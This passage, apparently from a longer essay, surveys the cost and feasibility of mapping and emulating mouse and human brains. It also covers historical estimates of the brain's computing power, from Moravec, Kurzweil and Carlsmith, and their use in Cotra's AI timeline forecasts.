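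Proofreading is the step that limits progress, and it can take up more than 95 per cent of a project's budget. People needed an average of 19 minutes to proofread each neuron in the best-known map of a fly's brain. A pyramidal neuron in mouse cortex takes them about 40 hours, even if they check only the nearby part of its axon.

### The first cubic millimetres

As of September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium imaged it and produced over a petabyte (10^15 bytes) of data. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread the axons of only about 1,700 neurons.

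The MICrONS map is especially useful because the team had recorded from the same tissue while the mouse was alive. In 14 sessions over six days, they imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons as the mouse watched videos. Modellers can therefore compare a neuron's connections with its activity, as they hope to do for whole fish brains.

The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a patient with epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104. The same volume of mouse cortex contains far more neurons.

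Two American projects are now mapping volumes of about 10 cubic millimetres, each 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. Harvard leads one, a $33 million effort to map part of the hippocampus. It seems to have lost support when the National Institutes of Health changed its priorities in early 2025, though the technical work continued. The Allen Institute leads the other, which covers part of a circuit that links the cortex with deeper regions. At the Harvard project's cost per cubic millimetre, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.5 billion.

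The NIH has not committed to a complete map of the mouse brain. *Inventing the Future* (2025), the NIH BRAIN Initiative's research plan for the next ten years, lists medical treatments, data systems and brain-inspired technology among its intended results, but not such a map.

### What a whole map would cost

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a map is to multiply the number of neurons by the cost of reconstructing each one:

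| Cost per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, but mouse neurons are much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading a mouse pyramidal neuron costs about $400 directly, assuming 40 hours at $10 an hour, and up to $1,000 for a customer who hires a company. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of their findings, projects that the total cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030.

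Multiplying the $400 cost of proofreading a pyramidal neuron by the number of neurons in a mouse brain can overestimate the total, because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny. The neocortex has about 8.6 million neurons, and proofreading all of them at $400 each would cost $3.4 billion.

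In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, published a more careful estimate for the mouse, whose main figures Schons reports in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project could take 17 years.

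The proofreading estimate may be out of date. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining fragments of neurons and rejects those that don't look like real cells. Schons reports that it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, and Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold speedup. If both figures refer to hours of human work, the older rate was about 800 cubic micrometres an hour. Proofreading a mouse brain at that rate would take 625 million hours and cost $6.3 billion at $10 an hour, close to the bottom of the Wellcome range. With PATHFINDER it would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million, or about $1 per neuron.

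That calculation assumes that PATHFINDER works as well on an entire brain as it did on the high-quality images used to test it. Schons thinks a complete mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. The Wellcome estimate for imaging alone was at least $200 million, so a $100 million map would require cheaper imaging as well as faster proofreading.

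Mapping a human brain would remain extremely expensive. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading one would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, at $500,000 to $10 million each. Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after that. But a human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging costs could increase by more than he assumes.

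The cost of later maps matters most for copying individuals, because each person copied would need a new map. To model a typical brain, researchers might need only one complete map and smaller samples from other people.

Storing the images is a lesser problem. Zanichelli and colleagues first estimated that, at 10 nm per voxel, a mouse brain would take 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a newer online version of the report, halves both figures, to about 0.5 exabytes and 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. Storing one byte per voxel instead of two would account for the difference. The lower mouse figure matches the Wellcome estimate of 500 petabytes. That is more than 40 times the nearly 12 petabytes in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's archives, but software can compress electron-microscope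 images by up to 128 times and still trace the neurons in them. At that maximum, the images of a mouse brain would take about 4 petabytes.

### Adding the proteins

Electron microscopes reveal little about proteins because the image shows only where heavy metal has collected, and the metal binds to membranes and many kinds of protein. Two synapses with different receptors can therefore look the same.

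Fluorescent antibodies can label particular proteins, but the light microscopes used to see them can't separate details less than about 250 nm apart. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that attaches to its proteins, break down the structures that hold it together, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. If the tissue becomes 16 times longer in each direction, details that were 16 nm apart end up about 250 nm apart.

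A method called LICONN expands brain tissue 16-fold and traces all the neurons in small pieces of mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy. Antibodies in the same tissue mark excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses and gap junctions, which electron microscopes often miss. Imaging about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, and 75 microscopes would need about five years.

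The volume of gel becomes a problem with larger brains. Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,100 times, so a mouse brain would swell to about two litres and a human brain to about 5,000 litres. Researchers would expand the tissue in thin slices, but they would still have to image all of it without distorting or losing much. Nobody has tried this at anywhere near the scale of a human brain.

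The amount of data also depends on how many proteins a model needs. Researchers have labelled more than 20 in one piece of mouse brain by repeatedly applying antibodies, imaging them and washing them off, but ion channels alone have over 300 known types. Each extra label adds about as much data as the first, so imaging a mouse brain with 30 labels would produce some 15 exabytes before compression. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of kinds of molecular data.

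Modellers may be able to infer some of this molecular detail instead of measuring it. The LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image, which could reduce the number of antibodies needed. Other researchers recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged their synapses with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. If rules like this hold across the brain, a model could include a molecule's effects without anyone measuring that molecule at every synapse.

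Protein barcodes let software match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to give neurons random combinations of 18 foreign proteins. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible combinations. Antibodies then reveal each neuron's combination. In a test on mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

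Barcodes help with proofreading, but they don't show which channels or receptors a neuron has. They also have to reach almost every neuron, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. Neurons have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive, so mapping a person's brain this way would require delivering genes throughout it before death. Antibodies can be added to preserved tissue, so they are a more plausible way to label a human brain.

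### Why nobody can record the whole brain

By recording a large share of the neurons in a worm or fish, modellers can work out much of what a brain map doesn't show, but they can't do this in a mouse.

Light scatters as it passes through brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The record of about a million neurons in one mouse covers only the upper part of the cortex, at two measurements a second. To follow all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at 200 measurements a second, researchers would need to collect data 7,000 times faster. Voltage imaging can detect individual spikes in mice, but in one recent experiment it covered just over 300 neurons for about 20 minutes.

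Electrodes can reach deeper, but they damage tissue, and each records only the neurons near it. During operations on human patients, surgeons have used a dense electrode probe to record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Genetically engineered sensors, which make optical recording possible in animals, aren't currently an option for people.

Models of mammalian brains will therefore probably have to rely on the rules that Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn from small animals. This is the strongest practical reason to measure proteins. Modellers might not need to know a neuron's ion channels if they could record its activity, but when they can't record every neuron, they have to infer the behaviour of the rest from other data.

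### How much computing power a human brain needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain model range over several orders of magnitude, mostly because they describe different models. Dividing each by the number of neurons makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per neuron | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2006 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^8 | neurons as detailed as those in Blue Brain's column |
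| Oxford roadmap, 2008, spiking neurons | 10^18 as printed, 10^19 as corrected | 10^7 or 10^8 | point neurons with 10^15 connections |
| Oxford roadmap, 2008, electrophysiology | 10^22 as printed | 10^11 | neurons with 10,000 compartments each |
| Human Brain Project's exascale plan | 10^18 | 10^7 | cellular detail, reduced for less active neurons |
| Newer version of the 2025 report | 10^19 | 10^8 | the simplest spiking neurons |

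The 2025 estimate is a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology because it leaves out the compartments. It matches the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons once that figure's multiplication error is corrected, so estimates for spiking-neuron models have hardly changed in 17 years.

Markram's 2006 figure is about the same size even though his neurons were much more detailed. He multiplied his computer's speed, 22.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, by the millionfold increase he thought a human brain would need, and didn't count the operations in the model. This gives a rough size for the machine, but the size needed depends on how many compartments each neuron has and how slowly the model may run. The exascale plan allowed a twentieth as much computing per neuron, probably in part because it simplified the less active neurons.

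The two versions of the 2025 report also differ on how much computing a mouse brain would take. The earlier one gives about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the newer one gives 5 × 10^15 to 10^16. Both put the memory at 1 to 2 terabytes. The newer computing figure fits the human estimate better, since both work out to about 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. That is roughly enough to update a few thousand synapses 10,000 times a second, with two or three operations per synapse for each update.

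Zanichelli and colleagues' newer version also relaxes the definition of a minimal brain emulation by accepting point neurons, whereas the earlier one required compartments. But it raises the share of neurons a whole-brain model must include from 90 to 95 per cent, so Shiu's fly model, with about 91 per cent, would no longer qualify.

A computer with a theoretical peak speed above 10^19 FLOP/s already exists. xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 AI chips when Zanichelli and colleagues described it, with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. That peak is for 16-bit arithmetic, so it overstates the cluster's speed at double precision. At the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s, emulating a human brain would take the peak speed of about 100 such clusters.

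Moving data is now a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A model of a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and the program has to read and update much of it at every step. Every two years, the peak speed of chips has grown about 3-fold, the speed of memory 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates make chips about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times faster and connections 29 times faster. Chips running a brain model are therefore idle much of the time because data reaches them too slowly.

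### The largest simulations

Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China reported a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

The wiring came from brain scans, which divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide and estimated how strongly the cubes connect. Each cube contained about 2 million neurons on average. The program chose individual connections at random, within the limits set by those estimates. The model had fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, and according to Schons it should have had five to ten times as many.

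The Fudan model was mainly a test of computing. The team adjusted it until its activity resembled a brain scan recorded during a visual task, with a correlation above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. But such a scan averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons over seconds, so a model can match it even if almost every simulated neuron behaves incorrectly.

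An earlier run on Japan's K computer simulated a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion point neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The modellers had no wiring map, so they based the probability of each connection on the distance between neurons. The model reproduced some firing rates measured in animals during a reflexive eye movement, but ran 578 times slower than real time.

In November 2025, researchers used more detailed neurons on a smaller scale. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) announced a mouse cortex simulation for "virtual experiments". It ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the researchers had to estimate most of the individual connections.

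### Why slow simulations can't study learning

The Fudan simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity, which takes a manageable ten hours at 120 times slower than real time. But at the same speed, an hour's lesson would take five days, and the eight hours of sleep that help a person remember it would take another 40 days. The six days over which the MICrONS team recorded their mouse would take almost two years, and a year of childhood would take 120 years.

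Researchers would also have to repeat the simulation. Testing every combination of three values for each of five unknown numbers in a learning rule, for example, would take 3^5, or 243, runs. Adding processors doesn't solve the problem, because each step depends on the one before and the processors have to keep exchanging spikes.

A simulation can run faster if it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. A conventional program may update every synapse 10,000 times a second, but neurons in rodent cortex fire only about four times a second on average, so this method needs about 2,500 times fewer updates. Keeping track of the spikes also takes computing, so the overall reduction is smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to be a few orders of magnitude. The method helps less with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because their voltages change continuously.

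Neuromorphic computers are designed around this idea. SpiNNaker's designers aimed to run large networks in real time, and its processors are programmable, so researchers can try different learning rules. The analogue circuits in BrainScaleS obey equations similar to a neuron's but charge and discharge much faster than a cell membrane, so the current version runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. At that speed, a year of experience would take about nine hours.

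In exchange, the hardware limits what a model can contain. A BrainScaleS chip has a fixed number of neurons and synapses, and its circuits can represent only certain kinds of neuron. Larger systems also limit the number of connections. Intel's Hala Point supports 1.15 billion neurons, 16 times as many as a mouse has, but only 128 billion synapses. That is about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 4,000 per neuron in the MICrONS sample.

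The models behind the 2025 computing estimates include no long-term changes in synaptic strength, so they would form no lasting memories even if they ran in real time. Adding a learning rule to produce those changes would require more computing. How much more depends on how much of a synapse's chemistry the rule has to represent.

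## Estimating the brain's computation instead of copying the brain

Someone who wants to build intelligence by any means doesn't need a model of the brain, but may still want to know how much computing the brain does. A computer with enough FLOP/s to do everything a brain does could in principle match it, given the right program, even if nothing in the program corresponds to a neuron.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares estimating the brain's computation to studying an old bridge before building a new one. A builder who counts the old bridge's bricks learns how many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer. Most of these estimates are much lower than those for emulation, and forecasters have used them to predict when AI will arrive.

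### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its job fairly well, and engineers had written programs that did something similar for robots. The retina reports edges and motion to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

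10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computation against chess. Deep Blue, which had just beaten Kasparov, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent reason to choose that fraction, and chess programs on ordinary phones now beat the best human players.

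Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also questionable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10^13. Carlsmith cites a measured retinal volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times larger and would reduce Moravec's estimate to 4 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15.

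Moravec also left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, adapting to huge changes in brightness, and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith estimated that newer neural networks for predicting the spikes of the retina's output cells use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. For a million cells, that comes to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

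Carlsmith considers these higher figures weak evidence, partly because the researchers hadn't looked for the smallest network that would work. Predicting a cell's spikes may also be much harder than performing the cell's function. A program that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, and that includes detecting edges.

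Moravec intended his figure for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for emulation. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one.

To get a date, he asked when 10^14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000. Supercomputers would reach that speed sooner, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do. Based on computer prices, he forecast that this would happen in the 2020s. By 2009 he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years, because prices had been falling more slowly since 1990. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for that slowdown and found recent prices in line with his original forecast.

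Hanson questioned whether hardware determined the date at all. In a 1998 exchange on an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, he asked whether, by Moravec's reasoning, AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and the rest lost their jobs. Moravec maintained that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

### Kurzweil's two estimates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made separate estimates of the computation needed to match a brain's abilities and to copy a person. For the first, he scaled up from working models of small parts of the brain. One simulation of part of the cerebellum used 10^8 calculations a second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations a second. He estimated 10^14 from a model of how people locate sounds.

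To simulate a particular personality, he assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection carrying 200 signals a second, for a total of about 10^16 signals a second. He then assumed 1,000 calculations per signal, because inputs interact in the dendrites, and reached an upper bound of 10^19 calculations a second. By his figures, copying a person could take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as matching a person's abilities. The rate of 200 signals a second is far too high, since most neurons fire only a few times a second or less.

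In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence by 2030. He expected a "singularity" by 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence and transform society.

### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of the Allen Institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that fast hardware is useless without software, and that to get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch.

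Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain would take too long because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look, so the brain's structure becomes harder to understand as they learn more. They didn't think a wiring map would solve this. In Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared such a map to a complete anatomical diagram of a bird, which nobody could use on its own to simulate the bird's flight.

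Lincoln Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. The Oxford roadmap had made the same assumption. So far, the worm is evidence against this assumption, because scanning its wiring hasn't been enough to emulate it.

Brain research since 2011 has largely gone as Allen and Greaves expected, and both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project missed their target dates. But slow progress in brain research delays AI only if AI depends on understanding or duplicating a brain. Allen and Greaves doubted that engineers could create human-level intelligence from scratch, because the AI programs of the time were narrow and brittle. Since then, engineers have made most of their progress in AI by building systems from scratch.

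### Does a short genome mean a short path?

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves hadn't addressed the arguments in his book. He mainly answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design can't be endlessly complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. He had made the same argument in 2010. A human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes. In a passage that Science 2.0 quotes, Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition would reduce this to 50 million bytes.

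A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 connections takes

10^14 × 37 bits ≈ 4.6 × 10^14 bytes

That is about nine million times Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome, and more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed one. The genome can't specify each connection, so it must supply rules for growing them. Kurzweil had explained in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that the initial wiring includes a lot of randomness and that experience then organises it.

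This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution designed every circuit separately. Lossless compression preserves repeated stretches of DNA, so Science 2.0's objection that they may be important fails.

However, a programmer who knows that the brain's design fits in 50 million bytes still doesn't know which bytes to write, and a short description can be very hard to find. Carlsmith mentions, in another context, a number called RSA-240, which takes only about 800 bits to write down. Its two prime factors are no longer than that, and a computer can check them almost instantly, but finding them took the equivalent of one processor core working for 900 years.

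Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). A genome produces a brain only inside a living cell, where chemistry folds proteins, moves cells and grows axons. Although the genome may be the shortest description of a brain, a programmer who wanted to run it as a program would have to simulate that development. Doing so molecule by molecule could take an enormous amount of computation, since the roadmap estimated that simulating a brain at that level would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

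The genome also contains nothing that a person has learned, so it can't help anyone copy a particular brain. Kurzweil's argument is most useful for building intelligence by any means, because it suggests that a fairly simple learning program could become intelligent through experience. Large language models fit this well, since the code that trains them is much shorter than a genome and nearly all the information in them comes from their training data. But researchers took decades to find that code, and running it takes huge amounts of computing.

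### Carlsmith's count of synapses

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the computing a brain needs:

- Under the mechanistic method, he counted the brain's signals and multiplied by the arithmetic needed to model each one.
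- Under the functional method, he took a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scaled up, as Moravec had done with the retina.
- Under the limit method, he used physics to set a ceiling. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith cites a limit of about 2 × 10^22 operations a second, although the standard formula gives about 7 × 10^21 at body temperature.
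- Under the communication method, he compared how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts had used this to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

He relied most on the mechanistic method. A computer can represent a spike's basic effect on the receiving neuron's voltage with one addition. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations, to cover complications such as the way the effect rises and fades. His range is

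(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is low because spikes take a lot of energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

An estimate that assumes 10^15 synapses, one spike per second at each synapse and one operation per spike comes to 10^15 FLOP/s. The Oxford roadmap's corrected figure for spiking neurons, with the same number of connections, is 10^19 FLOP/s. It is 10,000 times higher because it assumes that every synapse is updated each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived (a factor of 1,000), and that each update takes ten operations (a factor of ten). Much of the gap therefore depends on how efficiently the simulation is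 programmed.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. Carlsmith compared several models:

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated 100 times a second | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking neuron | 1.3 × 10^4 | about 10^15 |
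| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with one compartment | 1.2 × 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev's deep network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

He thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was already more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he based his high estimate on it. He treated Beniaguev's result as a sign that modeling dendrites might take much more computation, but didn't want to rely on one new study.

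He also had a reason to think that modeling dendrites needn't add much computation. Suppose a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. A neuron with ten branches adds 100 inputs on each branch and applies the function to each sum, then adds the ten results and applies the function again. That takes 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations, only 11 per cent more. But these totals are for one update of every input. If the program processes inputs only when spikes arrive but has to update every branch each millisecond, the branches could account for most of the computation.

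### Why he left out most of the chemistry

Carlsmith reasoned that what happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the chemistry that produces them. This is another example of scale separation, with the cell's outer membrane as the boundary.

Carlsmith accepted that chemical signals between cells, such as neuropeptides, also matter, but argued that they add little to the computing needed. Neuropeptides diffuse slowly, and many act on groups of cells, so a program can calculate one effect for the whole group. Neurons also release them rarely. By one estimate, a nerve ending fires about 400 spikes for each packet of peptide it releases.

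A rough calculation shows how little this could add. Suppose each of 10^11 neurons releases a packet every two seconds, and working out each packet's effects takes 1,000 operations. The total is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a twentieth of 10^15.

He applied similar reasoning to glia. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if each needed as much computing as a neuron, they would only double the total. They also use far less energy, which suggests they process less information. Slow processes such as gene expression should add little too.

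Emulation may still need molecular data, because a signal that takes little compute to simulate may be hard to measure. Someone training an AI system can skip the measurements, because the system doesn't have to respond as any real brain would.

Learning is a weaker point in the argument, and Carlsmith called it one of his largest uncertainties. The usual methods for training artificial networks only about double or triple the computing per step, but nobody knows whether the brain's method adds so little. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist he interviewed, warned that the brain's slow processes interact with its fast ones, so a program may not be able to treat them separately.

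The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith imagined applying the same method to a computer chip that nobody understood. An Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks 10^9 times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the method would overestimate its useful computing 200,000-fold.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21. His estimate covers only task performance, which a program could match without being conscious or having anyone's memories.

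### Cotra: from running a brain to training one

Even with a computer that can run a system as capable as a brain, someone still has to create that system. Engineers create modern AI systems by training, which means running a network on an enormous number of examples and adjusting its connections after each batch. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

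His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when somebody could afford such training for "transformative AI", AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report from 2020, she assumed the system would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, in case engineers' designs were less efficient than evolution's. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so running the system was not the obstacle.

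Cotra then considered several biological comparisons, or anchors, for how much computation training would take. The lowest is the computation a person's brain does while the person grows up, which is 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The highest is all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP.

She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on how much data artificial networks need. Larger networks need more examples, and a task takes longer to learn if the network must act for hours before finding out whether it did well. As a rough illustration, a system that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^15 seconds of experience would take 10^31 FLOP to train, or about 800,000 years on Fugaku. Training would need a thousand times more computation if each example took a thousand times longer.

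Cotra projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would increase spending. She combined these projections with the anchors and got a median date of about 2050. Uncertainty about training affects the date far more than uncertainty about the brain's speed, because Cotra's anchors for training differ by a factor of 10^17, while Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10^4.

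In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and that AI would become transformative once it could automate much of AI research. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. None of these reasons involved a new estimate of the brain's computation.

### Whether the brain's computing matters

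Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The date of AGI depends on when researchers discover a method that works, and a better method can reduce the computing required by an unknown amount. Moravec's forecast had the same weakness, since the right hardware could arrive decades before or after anyone knew what software to run on it.

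Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if companies will soon be able to afford as much computing as a brain uses in a lifetime, and later far more, it would be overconfident to assume that human-level AI is centuries away. This argument doesn't depend on AI working like a brain.

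This defence is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much less informative than people wanted. The brain shows that a certain amount of computing is enough for intelligence, but not how to train an intelligent system or how little computing one needs. Brain-based estimates are therefore better evidence against very late dates than against early ones.

### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card that performs more than 10^14 operations per second at low precision. But companies trained AI models in huge data centres and let millions of people share them, whereas Moravec had imagined cheap machines that each matched a person. He did predict that large computers would do the training and that robots would receive copies of the results.

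Running today's models takes surprisingly little computation. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, is weaker than the best models of 2026, but its developers published its size. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), at two operations per parameter. Writing 50 tokens a second therefore takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range. The comparison is loose, because a brain also sees and controls a body, and a model may write thousands of tokens to solve one problem.

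Training took far more computation. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about six operations per parameter for each token, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That much computation could run the model at 50 tokens a second for 28,000 years. It is also about three times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, though the model learned from far more text than anyone could read.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 20,000 times less than the 10^31 in the example above. Better algorithms account for some of the difference, because Cotra's estimates were for the methods of 2020. Still, AI became very capable with much less computing than the anchors she weighted most heavily would suggest.

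Carlsmith gave three examples of tasks a human brain can perform: solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to Nature within a week, and getting a perfect score on a university mathematics competition. AI systems can now do all three kinds of work, and some have solved mathematical problems far harder than those in the competition. Robots still lag well behind people at many physical jobs. Kurzweil's date for matching the full range of human intelligence is still a few years away, but it looks much more plausible than it did when Allen and Greaves replied to him.

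## Forecasts of brain emulation and of AI in 2026

Most forecasters now expect human-level AI well before a human brain emulation, though their dates for each differ by decades. The dates are hard to compare because forecasters define success differently and some do not specify how much biological detail an emulation must contain.

### A fly, a mouse and a person

Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives the most specific dates. He thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If they succeed, he expects a mouse and then a human to follow. He calls his figures for these larger brains optimistic and gives them wide margins of error:

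| Brain | Date | Cost | Date with his margin | Cost with his margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | about $100 million | – | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 2040s | $10 billion |
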